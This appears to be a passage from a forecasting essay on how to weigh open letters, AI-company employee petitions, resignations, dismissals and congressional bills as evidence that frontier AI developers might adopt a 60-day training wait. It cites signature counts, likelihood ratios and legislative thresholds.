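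Who signs is more informative than how many people sign or how fast the count grows. When the head of a frontier developer signs for the first time, a forecaster learns something about a person whose decision counts, which 50,000 more signatures from the public would not reveal. How much the forecaster learns depends on what the letter says, since three such heads signed the extinction statement and then kept developing frontier AI. Bannon and Rice don't run AI companies, so their signatures are weak evidence on the question about a 60-day wait. They are better evidence about Congress, where a bill may need votes from both parties.

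### Problems with the names

A signature count alone doesn't show what share of the people who saw a letter were willing to sign it. If an organizer writes to 2,000 researchers and 1,000 sign, we know that half were willing. If 1,000 people sign a public web form, we don't know whether 2,000 or two million others read it, and we can't tell those who refused from those who never saw it. The July 2026 statement by AI company staff is easier to interpret because outsiders know roughly how many people those companies employ.

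Signatures also vary in how carefully they are checked. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names it publishes. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in touch with the person or can point to a public declaration. But totals can include names collected elsewhere. An undated copy of its *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) observed that the Ekō version seemed to involve less checking. The gap between 71,390 and the 134,015 in the table may mean only that the copy is old, so it helps to record the date with every count.

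Filters miss some duplicates and invalid entries. The published list of organizations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration includes the French Center for AI Safety twice, more than ten other repeats, and an entry that reads "Self". A teachers' union and a one-person business each count as one organization.

Many people also sign more than one letter. Bengio signed all four in the table. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement together have 165,825 signatures, from a smaller but unknown number of people.

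The count is least reliable when the goal is to raise it. Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) asks visitors to "Help reach 1 Million signatures" and shows them five headings in place of the 33 principles. Another sign-up page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, invites people to sign if they agree that AI should adapt to humanity and not the other way round. If the organizers publish a combined total, it may mix people who want superintelligence prohibited with people who agreed only to that sentence. Advertising can also raise the count, and *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a campaign of up to $8 million alongside the declaration.

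Official targets distort counts in a similar way. On the British site, the distribution of signatures changes at 10,000 and again at 100,000, the numbers needed for a reply and a debate, apparently because signers or organizers ease off once they reach the target. When a letter stalls just above a round number, its organizers may have eased off without any loss of support.

### A letter as a source of common knowledge

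Organizers could reply that open letters are meant to show people how many others agree with them, not to measure support. The superintelligence statement says it "aims to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A poll probably created such knowledge in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues. A letter might do the same for people who share a worry and wrongly think they are alone, even if half the names on it are worthless.

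This reply has some merit, but a letter can make only its own contents common knowledge.

After May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei each knew that the other two had publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction, and each knew that the others knew it. None of them learned whether the others would slow down if he did. To learn that, they would have needed to sign a sentence such as "My company will adopt a 60-day wait if the other two do."

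A letter can also backfire if its organizers announce a target of a million signatures and get only 80,000, because everyone then knows that everyone else has seen the shortfall. A forecaster should therefore record separately what a letter's signatures show about existing thresholds and how its publication may have changed expectations. The effect on expectations can be large even when the signatures show almost nothing about thresholds, but it needs its own evidence, such as a company or legislator citing the letter when doing something new.

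### Reading a new letter

On the first day, a letter's demand is more useful than its signature count, which partly measures preparation because organizers usually gather the first names in advance. It helps to note who would have to act, what they would lose, and whether any of them has signed. For the question about a 60-day wait, a likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.1 is enough if only members of the public and familiar campaigners have signed. A ratio of 2 would be reasonable if the head of one of the three companies signs a letter demanding such a wait at their own company. That is a little higher than the ratio for Anthropic's June 2026 statement, because the action is specific, and far lower than the ratio for a binding contract.

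After a letter's first month, it helps to look for new kinds of signer and for signers who have made a sacrifice. More names of the same kind shouldn't change the estimate, however many there are. The superintelligence statement had over 15,000 names on its first day and almost 65,000 by that month's newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, and the second figure adds very little to the first. If signatures suddenly surge on a letter that had gone quiet, the cause is probably an accident, a news story or an advertising campaign. It's better to judge that event directly and not count the surge as a second piece of evidence.

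Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 letter from online video creators, is useful for practice. It calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but gives no level, date or length. The creators advertise more than 300 million subscribers, which measures their audience, not support for the letter. None of them can slow a frontier developer, so the first-day ratio for the 60-day wait is about 1. But the organizers ask for postal codes so they can send each signature to the signer's representative, and they plan to deliver the letter to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. After a month, it is worth checking whether any of those lawmakers has sponsored a bill.

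## Read petitions and other acts by AI company employees

A frontier developer's employees could slow it by refusing to work on the next model, a power the creators behind #TeamHuman don't have. Only a small group at each company knows how to carry out a large training run. If enough of them walked out, the run would have to wait, whatever the board wanted. Employees are also easier to identify than people who fill in a web form, and they risk more, since someone who publicly opposes an employer may lose a promotion, a job or valuable shares.

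Some acts by employees lack these advantages. A recruiter has less power over a company's pace than a pretraining lead, and an employee risks little by signing a statement that the chief executive has also signed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' statement of July 28, 2026, came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its signers worry that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They want the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", because the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist yet.

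The signers do not ask any company to slow down, or specify when anyone should use the tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, concluded that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some want more than the statement requests. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

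Both could sign because the statement asks only for the option. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers this a masterful compromise between saying a lot and getting important people to sign. Nate Soares, who signed the later statement against Anthropic, thought the employees' statement still played down the danger and would have preferred a sentence about the option to stop. Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers.

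The petition had 1,134 names on the first evening, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It reached 1,224 the next day and soon passed 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. By August 2 it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Six-sevenths of those names were there by the end of the first day, so the organizers had probably collected most of them in private, and the later rise adds little.

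The share of each workforce that signed is more useful. On the first evening, Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at each of three companies by its number of employees on LinkedIn, and thezvi republished the results.

| Employer | Share who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

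These shares are rough because LinkedIn headcounts are unreliable. The Google share is also uncertain because its signers gave their employer only as Google, and some work outside DeepMind, in divisions such as Google Cloud. The signers would be less than 0.2 percent of all Google employees, who outnumber DeepMind's by more than ten to one. OpenAI's total later rose to 394, or 3.8 percent, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

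Another 62 of the first day's signers worked at Meta, and a few worked at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Thezvi found only one company conspicuously missing, Musk's xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. This matters if a slowdown requires xAI's participation, because the statement provides no evidence that anyone there would push for one.

The signers also came from every rank. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, they included four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. akrolsmir's copy of the list includes recruiters, account executives and one of OpenAI's lawyers. Well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than the 4 percent average for the three companies. Senior people may worry more, or the organizers may have approached them first. If most junior staff weren't invited before launch, the 96 percent of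 employees who didn't sign did not all refuse.

Schulman wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It probably did. In June, a worried researcher at OpenAI could only guess how many people at Google or Anthropic felt the same way. By August, that researcher could look up hundreds of names and knew that the signers could too. The statement made it common knowledge that these people wanted the option of slowing down, but it didn't show how many would refuse to work on the next model if their colleagues refused too.

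Some forecasters nevertheless changed their estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, became more optimistic that developers and governments would choose wisely, largely because of the statement. Thezvi suspects that such changes happened because the statement may itself help and because its success revealed more support than people had expected. Only the second reason is evidence about thresholds that existed before the statement.

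### When management supports the petition

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had also helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

A petition is a worse measure of what employees want when management supports it. Suppose a petition asks a company with 1,000 employees to adopt a 60-day wait. Half of the employees privately want the wait if the company is near its threshold, and a tenth do if it isn't. If management backs the petition, 60 percent of those who want the wait sign, as do 30 percent of the others, who want to please their bosses. The petition then gets 450 signatures if the company is near its threshold and 330 if it isn't.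 If management opposes the petition, only 20 percent of those who want the wait dare to sign, along with 1 percent of the others, so it gets 105 signatures if the company is near its threshold and 29 if it isn't.

| Management's position | Signatures if the company is near | Signatures if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the petition | 450 | 330 |
| Opposes the petition | 105 | 29 |

A forecaster would have trouble interpreting 400 signatures on the supported petition, because a small error in the assumed signing rates could account for the difference between 330 and 450. The opposed petition has far fewer signatures, but nearly four times as many in one case as in the other, so it would take a larger error to account for that difference. A forecaster can therefore learn more about employees from 100 signatures on a petition that management opposes than from 400 on one it supports.

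In July, employees of Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's employees and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. This may be because management's attitude affects who signs, but Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI risk, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

On the other hand, management's support is evidence about the people who make the decisions. If Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a demand for a 60-day wait at their own companies, the number of employees who joined them would hardly matter. The July statement doesn't provide this evidence either. It demanded nothing from the companies, so signing it was safe for employees and required no concession from executives.

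OpenAI's next actions show how little its endorsement committed it to. On August 28, exactly a month after the statement appeared, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). This did not break any promise. Willison noted that OpenAI also joined a letter from 235 companies defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such models after their release, so pacing them would be especially difficult.

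For the question about a 60-day wait, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 seems right for the July statement. Most of that weight comes from the signatures of senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amodei's signature mainly repeats the position Anthropic took in June, so a forecaster who has already counted the June statement shouldn't give his signature full weight.

### Project Maven and the OpenAI board

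Employees have twice forced a major AI company to change course. In 2018, Google was working on Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

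The second case took days rather than months. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. By November 20, most of the staff had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a board member had voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever also signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that kept only one of the directors who had removed him.

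| | Project Maven, 2018 | OpenAI board, 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | End one contract and rule out warfare technology | Board resigns and reinstates Altman | Support work on tools for pacing AI |
| Who could grant it | Google's chief executive | The board | The US government, with other countries |
| Threat | More resignations | Nearly everyone leaves for Microsoft | None |
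| Share of staff | Under 5% | About 90% | About 10% at Anthropic, less elsewhere |

The number of signatures does not explain the difference, since a larger share of Anthropic's workforce signed in 2026 than of Google's in 2018. The Maven signers asked for something Pichai could grant alone, and everyone could see whether Google renewed the contract. But an official could agree with the 2026 request, fund a small research program and claim to have met it.

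The US government also doesn't depend on the signers the way their employers do. One reader of the blog thezvi argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as they did in 2023, and compared the July statement to physicists' appeals against nuclear weapons, which governments largely ignored. Another reader, who sometimes advises policymakers, replied in effect that officials know they lack expertise, and that a credible public signal makes it politically safer for them to act. Both may be right, since such a signal helps officials who already want to act but puts little pressure on those who don't.

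The threat in 2023 was credible because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so even someone who left alone had somewhere to go. Employees therefore didn't have to worry about being one of the few to leave, and thresholds fell across the company within a weekend. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

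Employees who wanted a slowdown would face the opposite incentives. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and a long pause could reduce the value of employees' shares. Someone who left because the company was racing would also have trouble finding another frontier developer that wasn't racing. In 2023, by contrast, employees could have moved to Microsoft and carried on with much the same work.

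The companies would also resist a long slowdown harder, because it could cost a frontier developer billions of dollars. Google gave up a contract worth only millions, and OpenAI's board gave up its seats. Google also went back on its concession in February 2025, when it removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons.

A staff petition about the 60-day wait could have all three of the features that the July statement lacked:

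> We will stop work on new models on March 1 unless our company has adopted a 60-day wait by then. This pledge takes effect only if at least a third of the pretraining team has signed it.

The second sentence makes this an assurance contract, so nobody has to stop work alone. If a third of the pretraining team at one of the three companies signed it, a likelihood ratio of about 4 would be reasonable. The ratio should be lower than the 10 for a contract between companies, because management might replace the signers or wait for them to give in.

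Such threats may weaken over time. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, Axios reported. thezvi expects employees of AI companies to lose their leverage as this continues. If AI systems could carry out most of a training run, a walkout by a third of the team might delay it by only days. The same petition would then be weaker evidence in 2028 than in 2026.

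### Resignations and open dissent

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in early September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt they had to get there first. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

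Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a petition, so Coxon, who had also signed the July statement, was clearly serious. But the resignation is weak evidence of how close Anthropic is to slowing down. People tend to leave when they no longer expect to change an organization from inside, so a resignation may even suggest that the company is further from slowing down than it looks. It also removes someone who would have argued for a slowdown. Prominent researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, including Geoffrey Hinton (Google, 2023) and Jan Leike (OpenAI, 2024), and both companies kept developing frontier models.

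Twenty resignations from one team in one week would be more informative than Coxon's departure, because the company would lose work it could not quickly replace and the people leaving would have shown that they could act together. The resignations would be more informative still if everyone offered to return on the same condition. Coxon's departure alone justifies a likelihood ratio no higher than 1.1 for the 60-day wait.

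Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic may have revealed more. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, the people with the most influence over Anthropic's decisions are more worried than its average employee. Marks also wrote that worried people keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Employees can therefore be very concerned and still have a high threshold for joining a coalition.

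It is less clear what Hubinger and Marks risked. Anthropic's chief executive has published similar warnings, so agreeing with Coxon may have been safer there than at a company whose leaders play down the danger.

Coxon's posts had a larger effect outside the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) observed in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged, though chief executives' calls for a slowdown soon added to it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. Amodei's essay calling for pacing also appeared within days, but the timing does not show that the resignation prompted it.

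Later that month, some AI company employees backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to halt advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (Betz, 2026, *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development*). These employees went well beyond their employers' positions, so each endorsement is better evidence of private conviction than a signature on the July statement. Comparing the two lists of names would show how quickly support shrinks as the demand grows. If 1,300 people want the option to slow down but only 13 current employees support a halt, few may be willing to stop work. If 600 current employees supported a halt, developers would have reason to worry about a walkout.

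### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

OpenAI said an inquiry had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or connect them with METR or the Hugging Face attack.

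The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she asked it to when she no longer needed the access. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both explanations. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In their joint letter, they also deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about how hard Astra was to monitor.

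Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence from OpenAI's inquiry. But the simplest political explanation, that OpenAI dismissed the three for signing "Pacing the Frontier", is unlikely, because nearly 400 of their colleagues and the company's chief scientist also signed it. Wang coined the term "pacing", according to the joint letter.

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are almost no evidence of how willing it is to slow down. If the researchers are right, the company tolerates less outside scrutiny than its public promises suggest, and its threshold may be higher. A likelihood ratio of 0.9 reflects that uncertainty. Better evidence will come from how OpenAI treats outside evaluators. The researchers fear that the company will use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. That would set back verification, one of Anthropic's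 conditions for slowing down. If OpenAI instead gives embedded evaluators the access that Altman promised in September, the researchers' fear will look exaggerated.

### Interpreting silence

Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier is now grounds for sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Whichever account of the dismissals is true, an employee who doesn't know why three colleagues lost their jobs may avoid anything that resembles what they did.

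Fear can therefore reduce visible dissent while private support for a slowdown grows. Suppose 200 employees at a company want a slowdown, and half of them are willing to say so in public. Outsiders see 100 dissenters. A serious accident then doubles private support to 400, but after several dismissals only one in five supporters is willing to speak publicly. Outsiders now see 80 dissenters and may conclude that concern has fallen by a fifth.

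Employees may stay silent out of fear, but they may also be satisfied with what the company is doing or think they can achieve more in private. Someone negotiating a 60-day wait with the chief executive, for example, has a good reason to avoid a public petition that week. A quiet company may therefore be near its threshold or far from it, so silence alone should get a likelihood ratio of about 1.

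AI companies have some history of discouraging dissent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. The following month, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a call for AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other channels have failed, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the statement by name, with the company endorsing it.

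A high share of anonymous signatures can suggest that employees are afraid. In July, 24 percent of the first day's signers withheld their names, even though two of the largest employers supported the statement. If a similar petition in 2027 had half as many signatures but 60 percent of them were anonymous, fear would be a more likely explanation for the drop than indifference. Comparing companies can also help explain a drop in dissent. If public dissent rose at Anthropic and Google DeepMind after an accident but fell at OpenAI, the cause of the drop would probably be specific to OpenAI.

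A survey can also protect people who are afraid to answer. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide employees into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus "I would stop work on new models if most of my team did." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 percent of employees agree with the extra statement, although hardly anyone has revealed their own answer.

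This protection makes the result less precise. If answers vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with groups of 1,000 and about 28 with groups of 100. The method could therefore work for a whole company but not for a pretraining team of 60 people. Outside researchers would also have trouble drawing a random sample without the company's help, and employees might not trust a survey the company arranged.

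Without such a survey, a forecaster can watch for events that make it easier for employees to speak out or leave, such as a law protecting whistleblowers or an offer like Microsoft's. The offer might come from a well-funded safety institute that promised jobs to anyone who left a frontier developer over its refusal to slow down. If many employees had been hiding their views, a petition could then grow from a handful of names to most of a team within days. Months of silence after such an offer would be real evidence that few of them were willing to stop.

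## Read bills, co-sponsors and votes

Legislators know exactly how many votes they need, unlike employees at a frontier developer, who can only guess how many of them would have to stop work before management gave in. A bill to slow AI normally needs 218 votes in the House and 60 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

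It is hard to find out how many members of Congress would vote for a bill to slow frontier AI. Most bills never reach a vote, and a member who supports a slowdown may keep quiet until a vote is near, partly to avoid attack ads paid for by the industry. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel ranks senators from the most supportive of a bill to the most opposed. If the president will sign the bill, passage depends on the 60th senator in that ranking, and if the president will veto it, on the 67th. Early co-sponsors, who formally add their names to a bill, are mostly among its strongest supporters, so a forecaster learns little from them about how the 60th or 67th senator would vote.

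### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most ambitious bill before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts an AI system as superintelligent if it either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar. It included systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, lawyers could have argued about whether the ban already covered models on sale.

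The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, slightly above that line, so the pause would cover almost all of a frontier developer's current work. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly the president nominated the department's leaders and the Senate confirmed them. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI and federal approval before deploying it. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

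Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar is a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Neither belongs to his chamber's commerce committee, which handles much of the AI legislation. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill had when they announced it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Steinhauser had called for an enforceable deal with China to end the race, so even people who want a slowdown may not support this bill.

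Congress.gov, the official record, lists each co-sponsor's party and date of signing. *Congress*, a Food & Water Watch petition urging members to support the bill, gives its numbers as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493. The co-sponsors worth looking for are Republicans, members of the commerce committees, and Democrats from closely contested seats. Another 20 members of the Progressive Caucus would add little, since their chair wrote the bill and, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, progressives also see it as a priority for the party's presidential hopefuls.

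The list will soon be out of date. Every bill that has not become law dies when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs under a new number, with no co-sponsors. The count will therefore fall to zero in January even if support hasn't changed. A forecaster can learn something about support by comparing the old and new lists a month later, because members who signed in 2026 and don't sign again may have changed their minds.

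### After the midterms

When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Republicans controlled both chambers, and the Associated Press thought it unlikely to pass. In November, Democrats won both chambers. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. An early count in *Democrats Take Both Chambers, Winning 228 House Seats and 54 Senate Seats* (AiSeek, 2026) also showed Democrats ahead in 34 uncalled House races.

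On those figures, Democrats could pass a bill in the House alone. In the Senate they would need six Republicans to end debate, even if no Democrat defected. A simple majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote rule. But President Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. To override a veto, Democrats would need 13 Republican senators, as well as 28 Republican representatives if they won every House race they were leading, and more if they didn't.

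| Route to a law | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed if Democrats hold 54 seats and all agree |
|---|---|---|
| President signs, 60-vote rule stays | 60 | 6 |
| President signs, Senate abolishes the rule | 51 | 0 |
| President vetoes | 67 | 13 |

The assumption that all Democrats agree is generous, because some want a total halt and others want only testing. The election still matters because Democratic leaders will decide from January which bills reach a vote, and hardly any AI bill did under the old leadership. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

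The model question closes on December 31, 2027, more than a year before Trump's term ends. Federal law could produce a yes by then only if Trump signed a bill, though he has resisted a slowdown so far, or if 13 or more Republican senators defied him. A law could also take months to come into force. The companies' own decisions are more likely to produce a yes.

### Slowing development or only testing it

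Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Many would not slow AI developers. The table lists the main proposals on frontier AI, strongest first.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would do | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence | Yes, at once |
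| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Halt new AI data centers | Yes, gradually |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Senate negotiators | Let the government block unsafe models | Only when it uses the power |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require federal evaluation of advanced AI | Slightly, by delaying releases |
| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (Democrat) | Give the government a testing role | Probably not |
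| House draft of June 2026 | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Override state AI laws for three years | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Set voluntary standards | No |

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office described the March 2026 data center bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would slow AI development only gradually, because developers could keep training models in their existing data centers.

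The Senate draft is the most important bill to follow. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require AI companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, a legal obligation called a duty of care, and would override state AI laws. A few days earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Blocking a model's release would not necessarily slow research, because the company could keep using the model to build the next one unless the law also covered internal use, as Amodei wants.

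The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Energy Department run an evaluation program for advanced AI. Its sponsor, Josh Hawley, is a conservative Republican from Missouri, and its co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, is a Democrat from Connecticut. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Such testing slows a company only if its model fails or has to wait to be tested.

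Maria Cantwell's proposal is a set of principles, not yet a bill, but it may matter more than its place in the table suggests. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her as the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which puts her in line to lead it in January. If she added a mandatory wait before developers could use new models for research, that would be better evidence that the coalition is near its threshold than 50 more co-sponsors for the Sanders bill.

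Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the Obernolte–Trahan draft in the House did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft could even remove an obstacle to fast development by overriding state laws. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill is also bipartisan, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that its standards would be voluntary.

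The two bills that would certainly slow AI come from the left, while the proposals with sponsors from both parties mostly involve testing or standards. A news report that bipartisan support for AI legislation is growing could therefore be accurate even if no more legislators favor a slowdown than before.

### Whether co-sponsors predict passage

Co-sponsoring a bill doesn't commit a member to anything, even voting for it. In *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, Kessler and Krehbiel (1996) studied when House members signed bills and concluded that the timing fit a message to other legislators better than a message to voters, which is how scholars had often seen co-sponsorship. Members towards the ideological extremes tended to sign first and moderates later. Many quick signatures from one wing are therefore normal for an ambitious bill, even one that has no chance of passing. An early signature from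 a moderate is rarer and more informative to a forecaster.

Wilson and Young (1997), in *Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, tested whether co-sponsors help a bill advance. They found modest effects at best, mostly on whether a committee took the bill up, and little effect on later stages. A long list of co-sponsors might suggest that a bill is popular, a politically mixed list might suggest broad appeal, and committee members on the list might suggest that people who know the subject approve. Because the effects were mostly at the committee stage, where the great majority of bills die, committee members' names are more useful than most.

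There is better evidence that support across party lines predicts success. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2023), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, found that members who attract a larger share of their co-sponsors from the other party get more of their proposals through Congress, even when their own party is in the majority. This may be partly because milder bills attract both parties and pass more easily. A Republican's support for the Stop Rogue AI Act isn't evidence that a Republican would vote for a pause.

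Suppose a bill for a 60-day wait is a few Republicans short of 60 senators. If those Republicans are close to supporting it, the chance that a Republican on the Commerce Committee co-sponsors it this year might be 40 percent. If they are not, it might be 8 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. The chance that a 30th Democrat co-sponsors it might be 90 percent in the first case and 85 percent in the second, a ratio of less than 1.1. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, the Republican's signature would be much stronger evidence that the missing Republicans are close to supporting the bill.

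A bill can fail to get a vote even when a majority of the House has co-sponsored it. *Cosponsors and Wafflers from A to Z* (Krehbiel 1995) examines a plan for spending cuts that more than half of the House had co-sponsored but party leaders wouldn't schedule. Its supporters tried a discharge petition, which forces a bill onto the floor once 218 members have signed. The petition fell short because some co-sponsors refused to sign when their signatures might help the plan pass.

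A discharge petition is thus a much better indicator than a list of co-sponsors. Members who sign one defy their leadership publicly, and the petition has a published threshold, as the Paris Agreement did. It can also set off a cascade. In 2025, Trump and the House leadership spent months resisting a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Only four Republicans signed the discharge petition, but together with all the Democrats they brought it to exactly 218 signatures, the number required, on November 12. Trump dropped his opposition four days later, and on November 18 the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1. Once a vote was certain, almost nobody wanted to be on record against the bill. Most members lost nothing by voting to release files, though, and a vote to halt a large industry would be harder.

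### Votes that cannot change the law

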